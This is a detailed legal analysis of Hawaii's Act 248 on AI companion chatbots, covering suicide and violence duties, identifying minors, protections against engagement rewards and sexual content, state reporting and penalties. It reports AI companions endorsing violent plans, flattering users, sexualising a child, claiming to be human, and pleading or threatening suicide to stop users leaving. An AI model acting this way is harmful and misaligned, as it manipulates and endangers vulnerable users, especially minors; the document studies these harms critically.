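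The State Council on Mental Health explained why this moment deserves its own rule, in testimony published with that of the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General. A young person may know at first that she is talking to a chatbot, but her judgment may change as her suicidal thoughts worsen. If she simply wants a response, she may care less whether it comes from a machine or a person. The Act's test of what a reasonable person would believe may not fully account for this, so an operator shouldn't assume that a claim is harmless because a calm adult would see through it.

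The most dangerous claims are probably promises of physical help. Someone who believes an AI companion is driving to her apartment may not call anyone else. A reply such as "I'm glad you told me" doesn't create that risk or suggest that the speaker is human.

Instructing the persona to be honest probably wouldn't count as a reasonable measure by itself, because such an instruction often failed in the experiment by Gausen and colleagues. An operator could switch the persona off as soon as its software detects a crisis, and then check how the model answers when users ask whether it is real. The change should be gentle, since an abrupt shift in personality could upset someone who trusted the character. The rule doesn't require the companion to keep saying it is a machine, so it avoids much of the objection to hourly reminders.

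### Encouraging violence

The House draft had no rule on violence. The conference committee added one after the last public hearing, so nobody could testify on it. The committee's report nevertheless describes the addition as language "to clarify" the operator's duties.

The rule covers only encouragement of "serious bodily injury", which Hawaii's penal code defines as an injury that creates a substantial risk of death or causes serious and permanent disfigurement or a lasting loss or impairment of a body part or organ. A broken nose usually falls into a lesser category. The rule therefore probably doesn't cover a companion that urges a user to punch his brother, but it does cover one that urges him to use a knife.

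The output must also encourage the user to injure another person, so a game character that tells a player to kill a dragon doesn't qualify. Practical instructions are harder to classify, because a companion that explains how to load a crossbow has helped the user but may not have encouraged the user to injure anyone.

AI companions can encourage violence by agreeing with users who propose it. The Office of Consumer Protection warned legislators in April that "AI sycophancy is a real risk", meaning chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In the best documented case, from Britain, Jaswant Singh Chail told his companion on the app Replika in December 2021 that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it replied that this was "very wise." Police arrested him at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day with a loaded crossbow, and a court later sentenced him to nine years.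 Chail had the idea before he began using the chatbot, which endorsed his plan but did not create it.

Most of the other evidence comes from lawsuits. Two families in Texas alleged that a Character.AI chatbot told a 17-year-old who complained about limits on his screen time that it understood why some children kill their parents. The court dismissed that case in October 2026 at the parties' request, without ruling on the merits (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). A woman injured in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in the attack (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*). The family of Jonathan Gavalas makes a similar allegation about Gemini.

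In a November 2025 advisory, the American Psychological Association concluded that chatbots had already encouraged "aggressive behavior" in vulnerable people. The governor's Office of Wellness and Resilience quoted the advisory to legislators. None of this evidence shows how often chatbots encourage aggression. An operator can find out for its own product by having testers play users who are angry at a named person in long conversations and checking whether the companion starts to take their side.

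Such tests should include users with delusions. If a man says his neighbor is poisoning him and the companion agrees, it may give him a reason to attack the neighbor. The operator could still argue that the rule doesn't apply because the companion didn't tell him to hurt anyone.

The Act requires much less of operators for violence than for suicide. If a user says he is going to shoot his coworkers, the operator must only have taken reasonable measures to prevent the companion from encouraging him. The Act doesn't require the operator to detect the threat, refer the user to anyone, or warn the coworkers or the police.

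## Working out which users are minors

Every duty toward minors in Act 248, from the AI label to the limits on sexual content, applies only when the operator knows or is reasonably certain that the particular user is a minor. Otherwise, the operator can treat a 13-year-old like an adult without breaking the Act. The Act doesn't require operators to ask anyone's age, and it doesn't define "reasonable certainty."

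### Two versions of the same test

The operator must give a minor the special notice when it has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of her age. The other duties apply when it "knows or has reasonable certainty" that she is a minor. Courts often presume that a legislature means something different when it uses different words, so the state could argue that "knows" is broader than "actual knowledge" and covers an operator that deliberately avoided finding out. But on that reading, such an operator would have to limit sexual content for a child without having to tell her that the companion is AI, which makes little sense.

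The difference between "actual knowledge" and "knows" is probably an accident of drafting. The January bill already used "actual knowledge" in the rule on notices, and the second Senate draft, *SB3001 SD2* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), used "knows" in the rule on other protections. House Bill 1782 used "knows" for notices too. Reasonable certainty is enough under either wording, so an operator can apply one test to every duty.

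### How certain the operator must be

"Reasonable certainty" has more than one meaning in American law. A business that sues for lost profits after a broken contract must prove them with reasonable certainty, which requires solid evidence but not an exact figure. Doctors who testify in injury cases often give opinions to a "reasonable degree of medical certainty", and many courts accept such an opinion if the doctor thinks it is more likely right than wrong.

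Under the medical meaning, an operator would be reasonably certain as soon as a user was more likely than not to be a minor. That is probably too low for Act 248, because the legislature put the phrase next to knowledge, and "certainty" ordinarily means more than "probably." But the standard can't require an identity document, because the legislature wanted to avoid mandatory collection of those documents, and a test that depended on them would protect almost no minors. The best reading is that the operator needs strong evidence about the particular user and no good reason to doubt it.

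### What the operator may already have

| Signal | Enough for reasonable certainty? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A parent set up the account for a child | Yes | The parent may have entered the wrong age |
| The user gave a birth date under 18 | Yes | Typing errors |
| The user typed "I'm in eighth grade" in a chat | Often | Role play and jokes |
| An age model gave the user a high score | Only if the model is rarely wrong at that score | Some adults resemble teenagers |
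| The user talks about homework and is online after school | Not alone | Teachers and college students do the same |
| Company research shows that many users are teenagers | No | It doesn't identify any of them |

A stated birth date is good evidence that someone is a minor but poor evidence that someone is an adult, because children have an obvious reason to lie about their age. The 12-year-old Hawaii girl whose chats prompted the bill had registered as an adult and then told the program she was a child. An operator should give more weight to what she said in the chat, or at least ask her age again, because an adult has little reason to claim to be 12 outside role play.

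The operator might reply that nobody at the company read the chat. Guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal children's privacy law, partly supports that reply. Under the guidance, a website may have actual knowledge if it monitors posts or if an employee sees a post in which a child gives her age, but it may not if nobody there is aware of the post.

Unlike a message board, though, an AI companion by definition retains information about its users to personalize later conversations. If a girl mentions her eighth-grade dance and the companion asks about it the next day, its operator can hardly claim to have no record of her grade. The operator's software already has to recognize messages about suicide, so having it recognize statements about age would be only a small further intrusion. The operator should also record the date of each statement, because a user who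 wrote "I'm 16" three years ago is now an adult.

Operators have far fewer signals about people who never log in. The January bill covered guests, but Google asked legislators to remove them in a February letter, which was published with the testimony of the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs. Google argued that operators could meet the bill's requirements only for people logged in to an account or profile. The Act's definition of "user" closely follows the wording Google proposed. Google's argument is reasonable for parental tools, which need an account to manage, but weaker for the other protections, because guests can also reveal their age by typing something like "I'm in eighth grade."

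### What an age model's score proves

An age model estimates whether a user is a minor from signals such as the topics they discuss and the hours they are online. Suppose an app has 10,000 users, 1,500 of them minors, and its model flags 80% of the minors and 5% of the adults as minors. It would flag 1,200 minors and 425 adults, so about 74% of the people flagged would be minors.

The operator now knows that most of the flagged users are minors. The flag alone probably doesn't give it reasonable certainty about any one of them, because about one flagged user in four is an adult. The state could cite the medical cases and argue that 74% is enough, but a court would have to read "certainty" loosely to agree.

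The operator could set a stricter threshold, so that the model flags only the users who look most like minors. For example:

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Minors flagged, of 1,500 | 1,200 (80%) | 750 (50%) |
| Adults flagged, of 8,500 | 425 (5%) | about 43 (0.5%) |
| Share of flagged users who are minors | 74% | 95% |
| Minors missed | 300 | 750 |

At 95%, the operator would struggle to deny being reasonably certain, but it would miss half of the minors. The 74% is also an average over everyone the model flags, so an operator that keeps the individual scores may be reasonably certain about the highest-scoring users but not about those just over the threshold.

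The share of correct flags also depends on the proportion of users who are minors. On an app where only 5% of users are minors, the same model at its original threshold would flag 400 minors and 475 adults, so most flagged users would be adults. An operator therefore can't rely on a vendor's accuracy figures without some idea of what proportion of its own users are minors.

Two weak signals can be strong together. Suppose that one minor in ten and one adult in 200 has typed something like "I'm in eighth grade", the adults mostly in role play. That is 150 minors and about 43 adults, so 78% of the people who typed it are minors. If the model flags 80% of those minors and 5% of those adults, it flags 120 minors and about 2 adults, so 98% of the people with both signals are minors. The real share would be somewhat lower, because the model is more likely to flag an adult who plays a child than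 other adults.

### Adults whom the model flags by mistake

Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance told legislators that chatbot companies "have the technology to estimate age." His testimony, published on April 1, linked to OpenAI's page on age prediction. But neither he nor the trade groups that objected to age checks gave legislators an error rate for any system. An operator would need an error rate for its own users, ideally broken down by age. Most errors probably involve people near 18, since a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old are hard to tell apart by what they type. A model can therefore have a low overall error rate and still misclassify many older teenagers.

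The Act doesn't prevent an operator from treating a flagged adult as a minor, so the operator can apply the protections without being certain of a user's age. The AI label hardly inconveniences an adult who is wrongly flagged. But an adult who pays for a romantic companion will mind the limits on sexual content, and the Act gives him no right to have the mistake corrected.

A sensible operator would offer him a way to correct it anyway. But if the app only asks for his birth date again, minors who were flagged can also lie to have the flag removed. An identity document is more reliable, though that is what the legislature was worried about. Using the model first at least limits how many people are asked for one, to no more than 1,625 of the 10,000 in the example.

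Some people can't complete such a check. In March, Aloha Independent Living Hawaii, or AILH (2026), testified on House Bill 1782 that some disabled users have no government ID, can't complete visual puzzles, or use assistive technology that doesn't work with the checks. It asked for several options, including confirmation by a parent and credentials from a school. Those two would help show that a user is a minor, but they would do little for a 40-year-old whom the model has flagged.

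### The complaint that the standard rewards not looking

Tobin asked for a broader standard at three House hearings in two weeks. His first request, on March 18, is in the same file as the Hawaii Office of Wellness and Resilience's *Testimony in SUPPORT of S.B. 3001 SD2* (2026). On March 24, he wrote in testimony published by the Hawaii State Legislature that "certainty" was "too definitive" and would let companies avoid their duties when users were likely minors.

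He is largely right about the enacted text. The state has to prove what the operator knew, and it will have little evidence against a company that never asks about age and runs no age model. A company that runs a model may learn that particular users are minors, and it must then give them every protection for minors.

Tobin's "should reasonably know" standard would probably have covered the Hawaii girl's statement in the chat, even if no employee had read it. It works less well for another of his examples, a platform whose own data show that many of its users are minors. An operator could know that 15% of its users are minors without knowing which ones. Tobin's broader standard would help those children only if a court interpreted it as requiring the operator to investigate.

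House Bill 1782 would have created that duty explicitly by requiring age assurance from services that posed a material risk of harm to minors. The checks were meant "to prevent access by minors where appropriate", which goes further than identifying minors to protect them. One draft defined the risk as a foreseeable risk of self-harm or suicidal behavior, or of unauthorized disclosure or use of a minor's sensitive data. A service that stored children's identity documents to check their ages would have increased the risk to their data.

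Common Sense Media supported the age assurance rule in testimony published on April 2. It argued that the federal children's privacy law has long been difficult to enforce because companies claim not to know their users' ages. But House Bill 1782 used "reasonable certainty" as the test for its other duties, and Tobin warned the same day that companies might claim to lack certainty even after checking users' ages. That claim would be difficult to defend if a company had the results of its age check on file.

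### The complaint that the standard makes companies collect data

Industry groups, including the Chamber of Progress, made nearly the opposite complaint, that the standard would push companies to verify users' ages. In its April 2 testimony on House Bill 1782, NetChoice acknowledged that the bill's "reasonable certainty" standard did not expressly require verification. But it argued that a company wanting to document its good faith would feel pressure to screen users "simply to establish what it knew or didn't know", and would end up collecting identity data from all of them.

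The argument is weaker against Act 248. House Bill 1782 included a defense for companies that complied in good faith, which gave them a reason to keep such records, but Act 248 lacks that defense. Under it, an operator that never checks ages is safer than one that checks and ignores the result. Some cautious companies may still verify ages because they can't predict how a court will interpret "reasonable certainty," but the Act gives them more reason not to.

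The privacy objection is stronger against a mandatory check. TechNet, a network of technology executives, told the same committees that reliable verification often requires more personal data from everyone, including adults. CCIA (2026) complained that House Bill 1782 didn't specify which measures were "reasonable and proportionate." CCIA also cited a 2022 review by France's data protection regulator, which found that no existing method met all three of its criteria of being reliable enough, working for the whole population and respecting privacy. That review is four years old, so it is weak evidence about the methods available now.

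A state office shares the industry's concern about data collection. In January testimony on House Bill 1782, published by the Hawaii State Legislature (2026), the office called data minimization (collecting no more data than necessary) the "keystone" of reducing long-term profiling of children.

In its findings, the Hawaii State Legislature objected only to mandatory data collection. That is a good reason not to make every user upload a driver's license, but it doesn't apply to requiring operators to act on what users have already told them.

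Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition proposed a rule of that kind on April 1. His proposed definition of "knows" covered any age the user gave with the account or stated in a chat that the operator had a right to access, as well as any age the operator had assigned to the user, for example for marketing. It expressly did not require operators to collect new data.

This proposal would have answered much of both complaints. The Hawaii girl's statement would have counted as knowledge, and nobody would have had to upload a passport. A company that estimated a user's age to sell advertising could not have ignored that estimate when deciding whether to protect the user as a minor. The definition would also have treated uncertain estimates as knowledge, so the operator in the example might have been treated as knowing that 425 adults were minors. That error is tolerable if the adults only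 see an extra label, but less so if they have to prove their age. The proposal would not have helped with an operator that keeps no record of age, though an AI companion that stores information about its users will usually have some. The final Act does not define "knows", so a court may have to decide whether a statement in a chat is enough.

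## Protecting users known to be minors

Act 248 gives operators four duties toward known minors, in addition to the notice that a companion is AI. Only the duty on sexual content is limited to "reasonable measures", so an operator that took sensible precautions has a defense if the companion still makes a sexual remark. The other three duties have no such limit, although the rule on rewards applies only if the operator intended to increase engagement.

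| Duty | Example that complies | Example that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals, with the intent to increase engagement | Ten coins for the first chat each day | Surprise coins after a random number of messages, added to lengthen sessions |
| No outputs that discourage leaving | "Good night, and good luck on your test." | "Don't go, I'll be so lonely." |
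| Reasonable measures against sexual images, direct sexual suggestions and sexual comments on the user's body | A well-tested filter that misses one remark | No filter, and the companion calls a 14-year-old sexy |
| Tools for users and parents to manage screen time and account settings | A daily limit that the child or a parent can set | Settings that only the child can reach |

### Rewards at unpredictable intervals

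A slot machine pays out after an unpredictable number of plays. According to *Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling*, this kind of schedule quickly produces frequent gambling that is difficult to suppress. If the machine paid on every tenth play, a gambler who had just won would have a good reason to stop. With random payouts, the next play could win even right after a payout.

*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* describes what may be happening in the brain. Dopamine signals reflect the gap between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets. The signal fades as the brain learns to predict a regular reward, but it persists when rewards are random because the brain can't fully predict them. *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* adds that animals given unpredictable rewards later made riskier choices than animals on a fixed schedule. This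 evidence comes from gambling and laboratory animals, so it doesn't show how much longer a teenager will talk to a chatbot that gives out coins.

Companion apps use such rewards. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. A researcher followed a script through each app, and two people independently recorded its manipulative features. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for their first visit of the day. Act 248 allows this because a daily reward is predictable, even though its obvious purpose is to bring users back.

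Linky also had slot-machine games and let users spend in-app currency to draw cards of varying rarity. If it offered these to a known minor, its operator could argue that every draw produces a card immediately, so only the card's value is unpredictable. The state could respond that players want the rare cards, which arrive at unpredictable intervals. Paradot awarded "relationship points" and sometimes raised a user's level without explanation. Using a secret formula to determine these increases wouldn't necessarily protect the company, because the Act uses the word "unpredictable" rather than "random".

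The state must also prove intent, which section 480-2 doesn't normally require. Internal experiments comparing session lengths with and without the reward would be good evidence. An operator might say that it only wanted to make the app more fun, but it would have to explain why that required unpredictable rewards.

Affection can also be an unpredictable reward, such as when a companion is distant for days and then suddenly loving. But a court would probably not consider affection "similar" to points.

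### How companions answer a goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors found that users explicitly said goodbye in 12% to 23% of chatbot conversations in three datasets, and in over half of the longest ones. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, they then tested how six popular apps respond. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each app and classified the replies.

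On the five commercial apps, 37% of replies used emotional tactics to try to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used no such tactics in 200 conversations.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person then received one of six replies and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 adults read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to quit such an app.

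| Companion's reply | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

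The curiosity hook kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit. Competition may therefore discourage companies from using clingy or threatening replies, but it gives them little reason to drop the curiosity hook. De Freitas told Karpas in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that people are poor at noticing this tactic. Those who do notice it are less susceptible, according to the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026).

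Curiosity and anger explained why people kept messaging, but enjoyment and guilt did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had answered a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

All the participants were adults who had just met the companion, so the results may not carry over to a teenager who has talked to one every night for a year. Guilt in particular may need time to develop. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romances with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. Some felt obliged to reassure a companion that kept asking whether they loved it. One woman's companion, a character created by another user, threatened to kill itself when she tried to end the relationship. The sample is far too small to show how common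 this is, but it suggests that guilt can influence people who are attached to a companion.

### What counts as discouraging a minor from leaving

Act 248 requires operators to "not allow" outputs "to discourage disengagement". Pleas and threats clearly qualify. The curiosity hook is harder to classify because it contains no request to stay, and an operator could call it ordinary conversation. The experiment is the state's best evidence that the hook keeps people from leaving. The state probably needn't prove that the operator intended this, since the legislature required intent in the line on rewards but not in the next line, on disengagement.

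Researchers differ on which messages and tactics to count. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companions, counts coercion and pressure against a user's stated wish to stop. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) also counts cliffhangers, "I was waiting for you" and even "Come back anytime". Hawaii's wording seems to fall between the two. "Come back anytime" invites a return but doesn't discourage anyone from leaving. The follow-up questions that repeatedly ended messages to Chen and Hiniker's participants probably don't either, unless the companion keeps asking them after the user has said goodbye.

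It is also unclear whether the rule covers users who have already left. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, and all five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined nudged users to return. When the researchers told each companion they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's companion begged them not to go. That plea would surely violate the rule if sent to a known minor. An "I miss you" notification the next morning might not, because the user has already disengaged.

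This rule is demanding for software that composes its own replies because it lacks a "reasonable measures" standard. The legislature wrote "reasonable measures" into the next duty, so "not allow" presumably means something stricter, though an operator could argue that it doesn't "allow" something it has tried to prevent. Even Flourish's perfect score is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, an app that received 10,000 goodbyes a week from known minors could break the rule about 150 times a week. The safest approach is to detect the goodbye and answer it with a prewritten reply.

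A prewritten reply would be dangerous in a crisis, though. Suppose a girl writes that she wants to die and then says goodbye. A good companion might ask her to stay in the chat until she has reached a crisis line, which literally discourages her from leaving. The House draft published by the Hawaii State Legislature expressly protected "safety-oriented responses" to minors, but the conference committee deleted that sentence when it added the rule on leaving. A court would probably read the rule together with the duty to respond to suicidal users and allow the reply, but an explicit exception in the Act would give operators more certainty.

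### Sexual content

The Act takes its definition of "sexually explicit conduct" from title 18, section 2256 of the United States Code, part of the federal law on child sexual abuse material. The definition covers real or simulated intercourse, masturbation, bestiality, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and lascivious exhibition of the genitals, anus or pubic area. Operators must take reasonable measures against images of such conduct, direct statements that a known minor should engage in it, and sexual comments about the minor's body or appearance.

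These rules leave out most written erotica. An AI companion could write a 14-year-old an explicit story about two fictional characters without breaking the rules, because the story isn't visual and the companion isn't urging her to do anything or mentioning her body. The rules usually wouldn't cover a picture of a woman in lingerie either. Other laws, including criminal laws on giving pornography to minors, may still apply.

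The rule on sexual comments fits the case that prompted the bill. William Caron, a resident, testified in writing on April 1 that a chatbot had called the 12-year-old Hawaii girl "serious and sexy" and "too damn tempting" within minutes. Both remarks are sexual comments on a child's appearance, though his account, published with the testimony of the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General, is second-hand.

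Users can receive sexual content without asking for it. Rauh and colleagues found sexualized material on the opening screens of HiWaifu and Linky, but did not test teenagers' accounts. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her companion turned every topic sexual and kept doing so after she objected. So an operator can't reasonably rely on a 14-year-old to tell the companion to stop. Reasonable measures would include turning off explicit image generation for known minors, filtering what the companion writes to them, and testing both with accounts set to a child's age.

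### Screen time and account settings

The House draft required operators to offer tools for managing "privacy and account settings", but to parents only "as appropriate based on relevant risks". The Act replaces privacy with screen time and requires operators to offer tools to the parents of every known minor, including 17-year-olds.

The Act requires operators only to offer the tools. They don't have to switch on a time limit, tell parents that one exists or show them any conversations, so the duty helps only families that find the settings and use them. The Hawaii State Legislature's conference report states that operators must make the tools available "automatically", but that word isn't in the Act.

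A parent who asks for the tools may also trigger every other protection for minors. If she says that the user is her 13-year-old son, the operator then knows he is a minor, and those protections apply.

The Act doesn't specify which settings parents may control or how an operator should confirm that someone is a parent. Giving parents too much access could hurt some children. The governor's Office of Wellness and Resilience quoted a warning from the American Psychological Association that some young people in unsafe homes may have no private outlet other than a chatbot. An operator can let parents set time limits without letting them read the chats.

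### The limits that the conference committee removed

The House draft would also have required reasonable measures to keep a companion from:

- leading a known minor to believe it was human or sentient, unless a clear disclosure accompanied the claim
- leading the minor to think it was capable of a romantic or sexual relationship with them
- using manipulative techniques designed to prolong interaction or foster emotional dependency, such as artificial rewards, "simulated exclusivity" or pressure to continue

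Google had asked the House judiciary committee to delete the paragraph containing these limits, without giving a reason. It said it was already trying to keep Gemini from claiming sentience to minors or making them emotionally dependent. The deletion would apparently also have removed the rule on direct sexual suggestions in the same paragraph, which the conference committee kept.

The attorney general's office objected more narrowly that some terms were undefined and that a clause on manipulation duplicated another clause. It recommended deleting only the duplicate and supplied definitions to strengthen the rest.

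Those definitions didn't fully solve the problem. They described emotional dependency as "excessive emotional reliance" without saying how much reliance is excessive. They described a romantic relationship as one based on emotional and physical attraction that could lead to long-term intimacy, which is an odd test to apply to software. An operator would have struggled to tell when a friendly companion had gone too far. However, the legislature could have kept the clearer parts, such as the limit on claims of sentience.

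Supporters of the limits argued that the danger comes from the whole design of AI companions. Imua Alliance wrote that many of the harms are about systems built to maximize time, intimacy and emotional reliance, "not just about a single bad answer." Briana Harmon told legislators that companions replace real relationships. The state health planning agency listed the limits among its reasons for supporting the bill.

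Two studies give this argument some support. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes how emotional reliance and continued use reinforce each other. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too heavily on AI companions, advises designers not to imply that the AI has needs the user must satisfy. A rule that applies only when a teenager tries to leave comes late in the cycle of reliance and use.

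A companion can also decline romance without being cold. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a safety evaluation, includes a conversation in which a teenager who has talked to a chatbot every night for ten months asks it to say "I love you." The chatbot replies that it has no feelings and so can't honestly say that, but that the teenager matters.

The committee's new definition may help explain the deletion. To count as an AI companion, a product must now simulate a relationship and use what it remembers to "facilitate ongoing engagement". A limit on techniques designed to prolong interaction would have applied to much of what makes a product an AI companion, and might have come close to barring minors from using one. The Department of Education wanted that result, but the committee may not have.

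### What the remaining duties still cover

In this table, "limited" means that the operator would have had to take reasonable measures.

| What the companion does with a known minor | House draft | Act 248 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be sentient, with no disclosure | Limited | Allowed |
| Calls her its girlfriend | Limited | Allowed |
| Says that only it understands her | Limited | Allowed, unless it discourages her from leaving |
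| Begs her not to log off | Limited | Banned |
| Gives her coins at random to keep her chatting | Banned | Banned |
| Rewards her for visiting every day | Possibly limited | Allowed |

The Act is stricter than the House draft about what an AI companion may do when a minor tries to end a conversation, but much weaker about what it may do before then. For example, a companion can tell a 13-year-old every day that it loves her and that her friends don't understand her, and still comply with all four duties, as long as it doesn't try to stop her from leaving and avoids sexual comments.

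The state might still challenge such a design under section 480-2's general ban on unfair practices. The legislature's findings would support that challenge, since they list "emotional reinforcement, and simulated relational attachment" among the manipulative features that concern lawmakers. The operator would answer that the legislature considered a specific rule against fostering dependency and removed it.

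## Reporting to the state, and how violations are punished

Under Act 248, operators of AI companions must report to the state every year starting in 2028. The state can penalize them for violating the duties already in force, and failing to report will also be a violation.

### What operators must report

The reports go to the Behavioral Health Administration, the part of the Department of Health that runs mental health and addiction services. The final text of Senate Bill 3001, the Hawaii Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists three items:

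- the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the preceding calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to user prompts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- its protocols for keeping the companion from promoting suicide or self-harm

The first report covers 2027, so operators need to be able to count referrals from January 1, 2027. The Act requires reports "beginning January 1, 2028" but sets no deadline within the year, so it is unclear whether a report filed in June would be late.

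The House draft asked for protocols to prohibit any response "about suicidal ideation". Read literally, this would have required operators to explain how they stopped their chatbots from discussing suicide, even though the same bill required the chatbots to respond to it. The conference committee changed the wording to responses "promoting" suicidal ideation.

The report may contain "only" the listed information and no identifiers or personal information about users. This keeps names and private conversations out of state files, but it also seems to prevent an operator from adding harmless context, such as how many users it has. An operator could probably include its detector's tested error rate, since that helps describe its protocol for detecting suicidal prompts.

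The House draft would have sent the reports to the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, which includes the Office of Consumer Protection. Health officials are better qualified to judge a suicide protocol, but the consumer protection office could use the reports to decide whom to investigate. The Act doesn't require the health department to share the reports with that office, publish them or analyze them.

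### What the number of referrals can reveal

Suppose that four companion apps have 100,000 users each, and each reports 1,000 referrals for the year:

| App | Users at risk | At-risk users referred | At-risk users missed | Referrals to users not at risk | Repeat referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate detector | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B: crude keyword list | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
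| C: very distressed users | 5,000 | 950 | 4,050 | 50 | 0 |
| D: same users referred ten times | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 900 |

The health department would receive the same number from App A and App C, even though App A refers nine in ten of the users at risk and App C refers only about one in five.

The Act also doesn't define when an operator has "issued" a referral. If an app always shows a hotline number at the bottom of the screen, its operator might count every session or none. The Act doesn't specify either whether operators should count only users in Hawaii. A national company could report one total for the country, which would reveal almost nothing about Hawaii.

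A very low number of referrals is more informative. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, an app with 100,000 weekly users would have about 150 users a week showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that app reported 12 referrals for the year, its detector would probably be failing. The report can't include the number of users, so the department would have to get it elsewhere.

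A sudden change in one app's numbers would also be worth asking about, if the operator hadn't changed how it counts. But a drop might mean that users are better off, that the detector is raising fewer false alarms, or that it has stopped working.

The legislature could have asked for the number of users, the number of different people referred, and the share of sampled alerts that clinicians confirmed. None of these figures would have identified anyone, and together they would have distinguished the four apps fairly well.

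### Who can sue, and what they must prove

A violation of any duty in Act 248 is an unfair or deceptive act or practice under section 480-2 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes (*Unfair competition, practices, declared unlawful*). That section lets consumers, the attorney general and the director of the Office of Consumer Protection sue over such practices, but Act 248 bars consumers from using it, so only the two state officials can sue under it.

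The conference committee deleted a clause in the House draft that authorized both officials to sue. The deletion probably doesn't weaken their authority, because the general law already lets both seek penalties. Radji Tolentino of the Office of Consumer Protection told a House committee on March 24 that his office could already enforce chapter 481B, which now includes the Act. He asked the committee to name the office in the bill only to avoid confusion. His testimony is filed with that of the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026).

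Section 480-2 doesn't require proof of intent, but Act 248's ban on unpredictable rewards applies only to rewards intended to increase engagement, and its duties toward minors apply only when the user's age is known or reasonably certain.

Act 248 also makes the state's job easier because the state only has to prove that an operator broke one of the listed duties. Under the general ban, it would have to persuade a court that the practice was unfair or deceptive. The Act gives operators no grace period to fix a problem before the state sues.

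### Penalties, and the clause the committee deleted

Section 480-3.1 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes sets a civil penalty of $500 to $10,000 for each violation of section 480-2. Those amounts are from the 2021 edition of the code, and the legislature had last amended the section in 1986. The word "shall" makes the $500 minimum mandatory once the state proves a violation.

Two other rules can raise the total. In one suit, described in a case note in a 2017 copy of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, the attorney general sought up to $10,000 more for each violation committed against elders, which could matter for companions marketed to lonely older people. A Hawaii appeals court has held that when an owner breaks section 480-2 while acting for their company, the owner and the company must pay separate fines, so the founder of a small companion app could owe a fine personally.

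The deleted House clause would have let the state recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. It would have capped the penalties, but not actual damages, at $1 million per operator, and provided for injunctions and attorneys' fees.

The committee deleted the House clause, under which the penalty for 500 violations would have been $500,000. Under section 480-3.1, it is between $250,000 and $5 million. Above 2,000 violations, even the lowest possible fine exceeds the deleted clause's $1 million cap.

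The cap might not have fully protected operators. The House draft also made each violation an unfair or deceptive practice, and the fines in section 480-3.1 are "cumulative" to penalties under other laws, so the state could have sought those fines on top of the capped penalty. An operator would have argued that this made the cap pointless, and a court might well have agreed.

### Why nobody knows how to count violations

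The size of a penalty depends heavily on what a court counts as one violation, which the Act doesn't specify. Suppose that a companion makes 500 pleas not to leave, to 40 known minors, over 25 days:

| What counts as a violation | Number | Fine under section 480-3.1 | Penalty under the deleted clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each plea | 500 | $250,000 to $5 million | $500,000 |
| Each child | 40 | $20,000 to $400,000 | $40,000 |
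| Each day | 25 | $12,500 to $250,000 | $25,000 |

Section 480-3.1 makes each day that a violation occurs a separate violation. It doesn't specify whether an operator can commit several violations on the same day.

The way violations are counted may differ from duty to duty. The rule against discouraging minors from leaving is about "outputs", so the state could reasonably count each plea to stay as a violation. A missing crisis protocol is one continuing failure, so counting by the day is natural. A year without a protocol would then be 365 violations, with a fine of $182,500 to $3.65 million. Counting by the day also seems right for the duties to take reasonable measures, because the violation is the inadequate precaution, not each bad reply that gets through. The state could count a late annual report the same way, at $500 to $10,000 per day.

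Hawaii's largest precedent favors counting violations generously. In 2014, the state sued the manufacturers of Plavix, a drug that prevents blood clots, under section 480-2 for failing to warn that the drug might work poorly in some patients. After a four-week trial without a jury, the court found 834,012 violations and ordered the companies to pay more than $834 million, according to *Using UDAP in an Action Against the Manufacturers* (2021) by Stephen Levins, then the head of the Office of Consumer Protection.

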